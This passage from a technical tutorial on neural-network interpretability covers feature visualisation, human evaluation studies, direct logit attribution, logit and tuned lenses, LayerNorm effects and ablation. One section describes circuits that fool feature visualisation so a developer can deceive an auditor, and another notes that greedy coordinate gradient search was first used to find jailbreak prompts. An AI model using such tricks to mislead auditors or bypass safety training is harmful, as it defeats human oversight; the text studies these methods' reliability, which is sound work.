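Yamauchi and colleagues found a large difference between architectures. They took the six coordinates of a classifier's final image features that contributed most to a prediction, synthesised an image to activate them, and gave that image to the classifier. For two ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, the classifier's top answer was the original class 92% of the time. For a vision transformer it was 11%, which rose to 99% when they synthesised images to activate the features of a sparse autoencoder instead.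 They attribute the gap between architectures to transformers having more entangled features. The choice of basis may also explain some of it, because a ResNet's final features come straight after a ReLU and a transformer's do not.

### Why the images look like noise

Without a penalty or other constraint, the loop usually produces fine-grained static that activates the neuron strongly but that people can't interpret. A small example shows why. The image has four pixels in a row, each between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and the unit has weights (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5). We ignore the nonlinearity.

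In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so this unit mostly measures brightness. An all-white row gives 2, but a striped row, (1, −1, 1, −1), gives 4. The loop will end at the striped row because the gradient raises the first and third pixels and lowers the others. Real networks are also sensitive to fine patterns that photographs rarely contain. Zhu and Cangelosi connect this sensitivity to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

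A simple penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This is 12 for the stripes and 0 for the white row, so with λ = 0.25 their scores become 1 and 2. The highest-scoring image is now a compromise, (1, 0.5, 1, 0), and it approaches plain white as λ increases. So the same unit can look like a stripe detector or a brightness detector, depending on the researcher's choice of λ.

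Other remedies work differently:

- **Blurring** the image between steps removes fine patterns. Averaging neighbouring pixels turns the stripes grey but leaves the white row unchanged.
- **Random shifts**, or jitter, favour patterns that still activate the neuron after a small movement. If the stripes move by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, the unit's output drops from 4 to −4. The white row still gives 2.
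- **Fourier parametrisation** describes the image as a sum of waves and optimises the size and position of each wave. With plain gradient ascent, this change of coordinates has no effect unless the waves are also rescaled. In the example, each step moves the image twice as far toward stripes as toward uniform brightness. Scaling up the uniform wave by 3 makes its share of the step nine times larger, so brightness now dominates. The stripes are still the maximum, but in a real network with many local maxima the early steps can determine which one the loop reaches.
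- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, point out the main drawback, which is that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

A newer method, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), also uses waves. It fixes the magnitude of each wave at the value for a typical natural image and optimises only the phase, which determines where the wave's peaks fall. The image therefore can't contain more fine detail than a typical photograph. It may still look unnatural, because waves with the right magnitudes but random phases look like clouds.

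VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, optimises an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real images, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. The activations are weighted by their relevance to the neuron. For an inner neuron, the real images are the patches that activate it most. The resulting images are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the intended class for 67% of VITAL's images of ResNet-50 classes, compared with 13% for MACO's and 69% for real photographs.

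In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of the other synthetic methods. But for inner neurons, they rated how well each picture matched the neuron's top patches, which is close to what VITAL optimises. VITAL also misses any features that are missing from the top examples it starts from.

### Tests with people

Whether a picture helps someone predict what the neuron will do is a better test than whether it looks clear. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using the inner layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

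The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones. They were also faster and more confident with natural images. Chance was 50%, so the raw scores understate the gap. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with natural ones. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap in raw scores was larger, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants were not significantly more accurate on channels chosen for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

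The new images were also photographs, taken from the extremes of the channel's range, which may have favoured natural references. Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs because the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images. Choosing extremes also made the task as easy as possible, so the scores are closer to an upper bound than to a typical result.

Supporters of feature visualisation argue more specifically that it can separate features that occur together in photographs. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a neuron responds to. An optimised image need not include the face if only the eye matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two versions of a photograph, each with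 a square covering a different part, and asked which would activate the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should be able to answer this.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred | 66% to 67% |

The figures come from crowdsourced participants, 50 in each condition. Synthetic images helped a little, but so did every other kind. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63% without any knowledge of the unit. The squares had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always isolate the relevant detail, and a finer test might reveal an advantage for synthetic images. This result doesn't support the claim that they are better for separating causes from correlations.

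Both studies used GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had refined the method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with 767 units from nine models and more than 1,900 participants. They left out synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them. For the other models, natural examples were always more helpful than synthetic images, with accuracy of around 80%. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images more useful, but still far less useful than natural examples.

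For two of the models, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with synthetic references fell almost to chance, and accuracy with natural ones also dropped sharply. People learn little about a unit's behaviour below its maximum from either kind of reference.

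*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study that applied the occlusion-style test to MACO, a newer method, with 174 online participants. Both the type of visualisation and the network significantly affected the odds of a right answer, so the older results may underrate the best current images. A direct comparison with natural examples would show whether these images are now as helpful.

### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

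The tests above don't explain why synthetic images are less informative. One possible reason is that these images activate the neuron through a different path in the network than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first built networks in which this happens, to show that it is possible.

They started with a GoogLeNet unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for anything that appears during feature visualisation, from the first noise to the finished picture. The rest of the circuit amounts to

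B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100, and a photograph gives F = 5 and D = 1. Since E is 1, B is zero, C is 5, and A responds exactly as F does. During visualisation E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to swap the visualisations of an entire layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. They added units with thresholds too high for photographs to reach, which made all 512 visualisations in one layer of a ResNet-50 look nearly the same and left the network's accuracy unchanged.

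A developer could use these tricks to deceive an outside auditor. They are less of a concern for a researcher who trained the network or got it from a trusted source. For that case, Geirhos and colleagues devised a check on ordinary networks. They took the visualisation of a class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of cats. They rescaled the similarity so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes:

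score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The score was close to zero in the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat had about as much in common with real cats as a photograph of a pizza did. The score rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because a picture without a background or natural colours will have different edges and textures. A difference in the middle layers is more concerning, because units there respond to parts of objects. But the experiment covered only final-layer units in one network, with one visualisation method. The result might be different for inner neurons, which have fewer layers before them.

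The third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows the input that maximises a unit, the input that minimises it, and the activation on each. Geirhos and colleagues asked what this guarantees about the activation on any other input. For most kinds of function the answer is nothing beyond the range, so the best safe guess is the midpoint. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for linear functions of two or more inputs. Consider two units that each read two pixels with values between 0 and 1:

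f(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

g(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so perfect visualisations of them would be identical. Yet at (1, 0), f gives 0.1 and g gives 0.9.

This proof concerns the worst case, so real neurons may still be predictable from their visualisations, and the participants who scored 82% evidently learned something. But a better optimiser can't fix the problem, because even the exact maximum reveals too little about how the neuron responds to other inputs. The same is true of the single most activating photograph. To predict those responses, a researcher needs either examples from the rest of the activation range or some prior knowledge of the function's shape.

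Feature visualisation is usually defended as a source of hypotheses, which is reasonable, but the evidence rules out treating the synthetic image as proof of what a neuron detects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside natural examples. If the top photographs all show dogs and the synthetic image shows only eyes, for example, a researcher can use photographs of cats and people to test whether the neuron responds to eyes in general.

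### Super-stimuli in a model of the brain

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) shows both the appeal of the method and the difficulty of interpreting its results. TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts the brain's fMRI response to video at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Bladon and Bent synthesised still images to maximise the model's average prediction over each of seven brain regions, such as the 104 points of the fusiform face area, rather than the activation of a single neuron. They subtracted the average prediction over the rest of the cortex to discourage images that would activate everything, and used no learned image prior.

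The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and jawlines in all five runs. Those for a motion-sensitive region contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the images were static. These results fit what neuroscientists know about the regions. Other results were less clear. The images for a region that responds to places showed parallel lines unrecognisable as a scene, and the best image for visual area V3 produced a stronger predicted response in V4 than in V3.

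The best optimised face image gave a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. Bladon and Bent say the optimised image activates the region about four times as strongly as the photograph. They tested only one photograph, so the ratio could change considerably with another. The zero point is also a convention, and measuring from the response to noise instead gives a ratio of about 3.6.

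Such an image is a super-stimulus, meaning it produces a larger response than natural examples do. It is good evidence that face-like structure raises the model's prediction for this region, because the objective didn't include anything about faces. It is not evidence that it is a better face, or that the model treats it as one. It also doesn't show that a person's face area would respond more to it than to a photograph, since Bladon and Bent didn't scan anyone.

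The size of the activation is also a poor guide to which image to trust. A colour version scored 0.343, almost the same as the grey one, but had a layer of fine coloured texture over the face. The run with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and one of the published face panels is a replacement, hand-picked as the clearest image the method had produced. Anyone using the method on a small network should run it several times and keep all the results, including those that show nothing recognisable.

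### Why text is harder

The gradient loop changes its input in small steps, so it can adjust a pixel's brightness but can't be applied directly to a prompt, because tokens are discrete. A researcher could instead optimise the continuous vectors that the model looks up for each token, but the result will usually not match any real token. For example, suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a gated neuron multiplies the two coordinates. Either token gives an activation of 0. The point halfway between them gives 0.25, but rounding it to either token brings the activation back to 0.

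Trying every prompt is also infeasible. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. Even checking only the prompts that differ from a given one by a single token would take about 500,000 runs at each step, about 14 times as many as removing each neuron in GPT-2 small in turn.

The common solution is to use the gradient as a guide to which swaps are worth trying. If e_old is the vector of the current token, e_new that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the activation with respect to the vector at that position, the estimated change from the swap is

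Δa ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

Say g is (2, −1) and the current token, "keys", has the vector (1, 0). Replacing it with "coins", at (1.5, −0.5), should raise the activation by 1.5, while replacing it with "key", at (0, 0.5), should lower it by 2.5. These estimates are rough because a gradient is only accurate for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore runs the model on a few hundred of the most promising swaps, keeps the one with the highest actual activation, and repeats. Researchers first used this kind of search, called greedy coordinate gradient, to find prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

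Left to itself, the search produces strings of unrelated word fragments, the textual equivalent of static. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) deals with this by also scoring each prompt's fluency, which it measures by how well the model itself predicts the prompt's tokens. The combined score is

a(x) − λH(x)

where H is the average of −log p over the tokens and p is the probability that the model gave each one. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 5 and an H of 3, and another has an activation of 9 and an H of 8. A typical token has a probability of about 1 in 20 in the first prompt and 1 in 3,000 in the second. With λ = 0.5 the second prompt wins by 5 to 3.5, and with λ = 1 the first wins by 2 to 1.

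The method keeps a population of prompts and improves the best one for each of several values of λ. This produces a series of prompts, from ordinary sentences with moderate activations to strange ones with very high activations. The paper demonstrates this on neurons, output logits and arbitrary directions in a model's activations.

The series is more useful than a single prompt because it shows how far the text has to depart from normal language before the activation rises. If fluent prompts about household objects activate a "plural nouns" neuron as much as its top passages do, the researcher learns something about its behaviour on ordinary text. If only gibberish does, the neuron may never activate that strongly in practice. Fluency is still a weak safeguard when the model is small, because GPT-2 small can assign fairly high probability to text that no one would write, such as the same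 phrase repeated many times.

Feature visualisation is most practical for looking for mistakes in a neuron's label. A researcher can start the search from passages that don't fit the label and see whether swapping a few tokens makes the neuron fire. If the label is "plural nouns", for example, a fluent prompt that contains no plural noun but activates the neuron strongly is a counterexample, even if nothing like it appeared in the data.

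## Direct logit attribution: what a neuron adds to the output

Direct logit attribution measures part of a neuron's effect on the output. The final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so a researcher can split a logit difference into one term per component with a single run of the model and no extra training.

### Splitting the logit difference

At the last position, the final residual stream is

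r = e + (sum of attention head outputs) + (sum of a_j v_j over all neurons) + b

Here e is the vector that started the stream, a_j is the activation of neuron j, v_j is its value vector (its output weights), and b collects the constant biases. In the final LayerNorm, every step is simple to handle except the division by σ, the standard deviation of r's entries. The mean subtraction and learned scale can go into the unembedding matrix, and the shift adds a constant to each logit. The logit of token t is then

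logit(t) = u_t · r / σ + c_t

where u_t is the token's unembedding vector, meaning its column of the adjusted matrix, and c_t is the constant. Subtracting the logit of "is" from that of "are" gives

logit difference = (u_are − u_is) · r / σ + (c_are − c_is)

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so every component has its own term. For neuron j it is

a_j × [v_j · (u_are − u_is)] / σ

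The method is approximate because it fixes σ at its value from the current run, although σ depends on the whole of r. With σ fixed, the terms add up exactly to the logit difference. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction. For these, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the same formula with the root mean square of r in place of σ.

Suppose that on "The keys near the cabinet", a late neuron has an activation of 4 at "cabinet", that its value vector has a dot product of 0.9 with u_are − u_is, and that σ is 12. (All three numbers are illustrative.) The neuron's term is

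4 × 0.9 / 12 = 0.30 logits

A neuron that adds 0.30 to the logit difference between "are" and "is" multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by e^0.30, or about 1.35. If the full logit difference is 1.5, the neuron accounts for a fifth of it.

Repeating the calculation on the other prompt shows whether the neuron helps to explain the model's choice. If its activation at "cabinet" falls to 1 when the subject is "key", the term falls to 0.075, and the neuron accounts for 0.225 logits of the difference between the two prompts. If the activation stays at 4, the neuron pushes towards "are" equally on both prompts and explains none of the difference.

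*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in a one-layer model that can output an "abort" token after an invalid step. On invalid inputs, the MLP block contributed 29.6 to the logit of "abort". Changing one earlier token to make the step valid reduced this contribution to 1.5. The contribution of everything before the MLP changed little, from −0.68 to −1.15, so the model converted the evidence into an "abort" signal almost entirely in the MLP.

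A researcher can also average the terms over many inputs. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) did this for a transformer trained on a number puzzle similar to Sudoku, splitting the inputs by whether a digit already appeared in a column. When it did, one attention head lowered the digit's logit in that column by about 1.43 and raised it in the neighbouring columns by 0.17. The neighbouring columns are a useful control, because a head that lowered the digit's logit everywhere would not be enforcing the rule against repeating a digit in a column.

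### Why percentages can mislead

Because the terms have different signs, expressing one as a share of the total can be misleading. If five neurons contribute 2, 1.5, 1, −1.4 and −1.6, the logit difference is 1.5, and the first neuron's share is 133%.

Real models have far more cancellation than this. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and split the predicted token's logit, measured relative to the vocabulary average, into contributions from 46,080 components (36,864 neurons and 9,216 individual attention-head channels). On a typical prediction, the negative contributions added up to about 20 times the net total in magnitude. It took only 53 components to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

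The smaller count is low partly because it adds the largest positive terms first. If the negative terms total 20 times the net, the positive terms total 21 times the net, and the 53 components account for only about 4% of the positive contributions. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that they explain 90% of a prediction. The ranking is still useful, since removing the 128 highest-ranked components changed nearly every prediction in Oskin's test, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%.

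### Reading output weights as a list of tokens

The dot product of a neuron's value vector with a token's unembedding vector doesn't depend on the prompt, so a researcher can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model, then sort the results to find the tokens that the neuron promotes most. For the neuron above, the products might be 0.7 for "are", 0.6 for "were", 0.5 for "have" and −0.2 for "is". Only the differences between these products affect the probabilities, such as the 0.9 between "are" and "is" in the worked example.

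In a gated model, a negative activation reverses the value vector, so the bottom of the list matters as much as the top. Oskin found that in gated models nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations. A researcher who reads only the top of the list would get the effect of those components backwards.

There is good evidence that these lists predict what happens when a component becomes more active. Oskin amplified single components in 360 trials, and in 97% of them the tokens on the component's own list rose more than those on other components' lists. The lists are less informative about what a neuron does in ordinary use, which also depends on when it fires. Oskin estimates that the output weights alone narrow the possibilities only to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

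His alternative is to collect the tokens a component helps to predict. Across 1.5 million predictions, nearly half of all components had a coherent set of tokens, usually a grammatical class such as first names or units of measurement. In the first layers, only 1% to 2% of neurons were among the top contributors often enough to judge, compared with 95% in the last layer. This suggests output-weight lists are also most useful for late neurons. An early neuron's value vector may mainly affect later components, in which case its nearest tokens may mean very little.

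A list can also look meaningless even when the neuron has a clear function. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of these, in Pythia 410M, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. The top of its list would probably be rare tokens with no shared subject.

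### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream at a middle layer instead of the output of one component. If r_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

lens(ℓ) = LayerNorm(r_ℓ) W_U

The logit lens decodes the residual stream at an intermediate layer into the logits the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one.

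On the agreement prompt, a researcher could plot the decoded logit difference after each layer to find where the logit for "are" exceeds the logit for "is". The lens divides by the standard deviation at layer ℓ, while direct logit attribution divides by the final one, so their values are not directly comparable. Suppose the stream after layer 6 has a dot product of 3.6 with u_are − u_is, and the standard deviation is 6 there and 12 at the end. The lens then gives 0.60 and direct logit attribution gives 0.30 for the same content.

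The logit lens works much less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top decoded token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the decoded predictions also systematically favoured certain tokens. Averaged over a dataset, they differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

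Belrose and colleagues give two main reasons. Later layers don't add zero on average, so leaving them out shifts the result, and the model may represent the same information along different directions at different depths. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(ℓ) = LayerNorm(A_ℓ r_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the decoded distribution is as close as possible to the model's final one. For GPT-2 small, each matrix A_ℓ has about 590,000 entries. Training a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs, far less compute than training a set of transcoders.

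The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time and measured the effect on the lens and on the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89.

Researchers have to interpret a trained lens as well as the model, which is why Oskin avoids using one. He also found that, in his model, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounted for about 74% of what a typical layer added. The tuned lens is built around a linear map too, so it may reproduce some of the later layers' routine computation and decode a prediction that the model has not yet reached at layer ℓ.

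Both lenses show what a researcher can decode from the stream, which may differ from what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. At "keys", for example, the stream can carry the plural number that the verb will need, while the top decoded tokens are "to" and "in". To guard against these problems, *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the logit lens only on a model's last ten layers, and *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) follows up its readings by changing the activations.

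### Early neurons that look idle

Direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects, so it misses an early neuron that detects the plural at "keys". The sum at "cabinet" has no term for that neuron, and the method attributes the neuron's whole effect to the attention head that carries its signal forward.

We can trace a head's contribution one step further back because its output is a weighted sum over positions. A term of 0.8 for the head might split into 0.7 from "keys" and 0.1 from the other positions. The residual stream at "keys" is also a sum, so the 0.7 can be split further, down to single neurons. But this treats the head's attention weights as fixed, so it misses any neuron whose role is to make the head attend to "keys".

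Early neurons at the last position have a direct term, but it may be a small part of their effect. Oskin added a small vector to the residual stream at various depths and measured its cosine similarity to the resulting change in the final stream. For vectors added before layer 2, the similarity was 0.11, so nearly all of the change came from later components responding to the addition. For vectors added just before the last layer, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the type of vector.

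Direct logit attribution is therefore biased towards late layers. In the same model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-ranked components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the 16 highest-ranked from the earlier half changed 29%. A direct term near zero is thus poor evidence that an early neuron has no effect on the output.

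Large terms are more informative. Across components, the share of credit correlated at 0.60 with the damage from removal. Removing a component with less than 5% of the credit for a token lowered that token's logit by about a third, while removing one with more than 15% lowered it by over two. The terms still can't be treated as predictions of removal's effect, partly because the remaining components often compensate.

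### Erasure by later components

A component can also have a large term that a later component cancels. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a residual stream 512 numbers wide. They measured how much of a vector b is present in another vector a with the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

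If b is (2, 0) and a is (1, 3), the ratio is 0.5, because a goes half as far in b's direction as b does. A ratio of 1 means that a goes as far in that direction as b does, and a negative ratio means that a's component along b points in the opposite direction.

Janiak and colleagues took b to be the output of one attention head in the first layer and tracked its ratio in the residual stream. The ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the values these six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were reading the earlier output and subtracting it. A plausible reason is that the residual stream has limited room, and clearing old information makes space for new.

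Direct logit attribution gives the first head and the erasing heads separate terms, which tend to cancel. Over 30 text samples, the two terms had a correlation of −0.70. For each logit that the first head appeared to contribute, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model correctly predicts "bottom". According to the attribution, the first head raised the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed, and this held for 300 random inputs. The head's output happened to align with "bottom" regardless of the prompt, and later heads would remove much of it anyway. For four other heads with large contributions, unrelated text changed the contributions substantially, as expected.

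The arithmetic was correct throughout, but it would be a mistake to interpret the first head's term without the terms that cancel it. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching. The paired prompts in the running example partly protect against this mistake, because a component that always favours "are" by the same amount drops out of the comparison. The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how common erasure is or how often it affects neurons.

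### Confidence neurons and the LayerNorm scale

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing σ, which direct logit attribution holds fixed. If a neuron's value vector is perpendicular to every token's unembedding vector, its attribution is zero for every token, but its output can still lengthen the residual stream. If this raises σ from 12 to 15, every logit shrinks towards its constant, and (ignoring the constants) the logit difference falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The top token stays the same, but the odds of "are" over "is" fall from about 4.5 to 3.3.

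Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, in real models. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 small for neurons with large output weights but little effect on the relative sizes of the logits. These neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero.

To measure the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and recorded the change in the model's loss, which is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the correct token. They did this once with σ free to change and once with σ held at its original value. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons in the last layer, but they differed substantially for six confidence neurons. For some of those six, holding σ fixed removed most of the effect.

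The strongest example is neuron 2,378 in the last layer, which acts as a hedge by slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where the model assigns one next token a very high probability. Capping its activation at its earlier average on this text reduced the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%.

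Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. A researcher can screen for them using only the weights, by calculating how much of a neuron's value vector lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. If that share is high, an attribution near zero is weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

### How large the error is

Confidence neurons are an extreme case, but every component has some influence on σ. To find a component's true direct effect, a researcher can subtract its output c from the final stream and normalise again:

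direct effect = LayerNorm(r) W_U − LayerNorm(r − c) W_U

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared direct logit attribution with the true effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

That is a large error, but it concerns heads rather than neurons, and the logit of the correct token rather than a logit difference. The second distinction can matter a great deal. Suppose a component adds 0.30 to the logit of "are" and nothing to that of "is", and that removing it lowers σ from 12 to 11.9. Ignoring the constants, the lower σ raises all the remaining logits by about 0.8%:

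| Measure | With the component | Without it | True direct effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 14.00 | 13.82 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | 1.50 | 1.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The attribution overstates the effect on the single logit by more than 60%, but is off by less than 4% for the difference. A change in σ rescales everything that remains, which shifts a value of 14 much more than a value of 1.5. Oskin found a related problem in the released GPT-2. When he removed components and measured the raw logit, the ratio of the actual drop to the predicted drop was negative. He recommends measuring the gap between the top token's logit and its closest competitor's instead.

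A smaller output changes σ less, but its direct contribution shrinks in proportion, so the percentage error can be as large for a single neuron as for a larger component. Stolfo and colleagues' result for random neurons is more reassuring, though they measured loss and tested only the last layer. Together, the two studies suggest that the error in a typical late neuron's share of a logit difference is well below 49%, but neither measured it directly.

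Computing a neuron's exact direct effect requires only the recorded residual stream and one new normalisation, not another run of the model. Unlike the attributions, the exact effects don't add up to the total, so it makes sense to rank the neurons by attribution and then recompute the highest-ranked ones exactly.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues also removed the source of the error by replacing the changing σ in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. They did this one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement so that it could adapt. For GPT-2 small this took 300 training steps. In the resulting model, the attribution error for heads was 0%, because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. A copy given the same amount of fine-tuning but with its LayerNorms kept had an error of 58%, so the fine-tuning alone didn't help.

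The change makes the model slightly worse at predicting text. On a filtered set of varied documents, the loss of GPT-2 small rose from 2.79 to 2.88, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell by about 8%. The loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only 0.03. On the unfiltered documents, however, the altered XL model averaged a loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was nearly normal, so a few sequences on which it was extremely overconfident probably caused the high average.

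A model with LayerNorm removed can have a similar loss to the original but work differently inside. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token of a text grows to nearly ten times its length at other positions, and many attention heads attend to that token by default. In the altered version, the stream at the first token is no longer unusually long, fewer heads attend to that token, and the model is more confident. Baroni and colleagues say that researchers can use the altered models as stand-ins for the originals, but with caution because the similarity "is not exact". Removing LayerNorm also didn't improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation.

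A finding about a neuron in the altered model therefore needs a second test in the original. For example, in the original GPT-2 Medium, setting confidence neuron 3,144 of the last layer to its average value changed the loss more than doing the same to either of the two other confidence neurons tested, but the same change had no effect in the altered model.

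## Ablation: what changes when a component is removed

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value and measures how the output changes. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes indirect effects. The size of the change depends on the replacement value, and later components often make up for part of the loss.

### The procedure and its variants

For a single neuron, the steps are:

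1. Run the model on the prompts and record the logit difference for each.
2. Run it again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with a replacement value. Everything later in the model then works from the new value.
3. Subtract the original logit difference from the new one.

The researcher must also choose where to overwrite the activation. To test whether a neuron detects the plural at "keys", for example, it makes sense to change the neuron's activation only at that position.

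There are four common replacement values:

| Variant | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the neuron's average activation over a dataset |
| Resample | its activation on a randomly chosen input |
| Optimal | the constant that changes the model's output least, on average |

Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define the constant as

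a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_a(x), M(x))]

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M_a(x) is its output with the activation set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. A single neuron needs only one number, so a researcher can simply try a few dozen values.

None of the four replacements carries information about the current prompt. Activation patching instead uses the value from a closely matched prompt, so part of that information remains.

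### Why zero is arbitrary

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning. Suppose a neuron's activations on five prompts are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 12, with a mean of 5. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and that changing the activation doesn't alter the output of any later component.

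| Variant | Effect on the first prompt | Average size of the effect, all five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean | +0.20 | 0.28 |
| Resample | +0.20 on average | 0.30 |
| Optimal (3) | 0 | 0.20 |

Even the sign of the neuron's measured effect depends on the variant. On the first prompt, the neuron supports "are" according to zero ablation and opposes it according to mean ablation. Both calculations are correct, because the neuron's activation of 3 is above zero but below its mean.

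Many neurons are near zero on most text, and their mean activation is close to zero too. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for neurons that are active nearly all the time, which are easy to spot in a histogram of activations.

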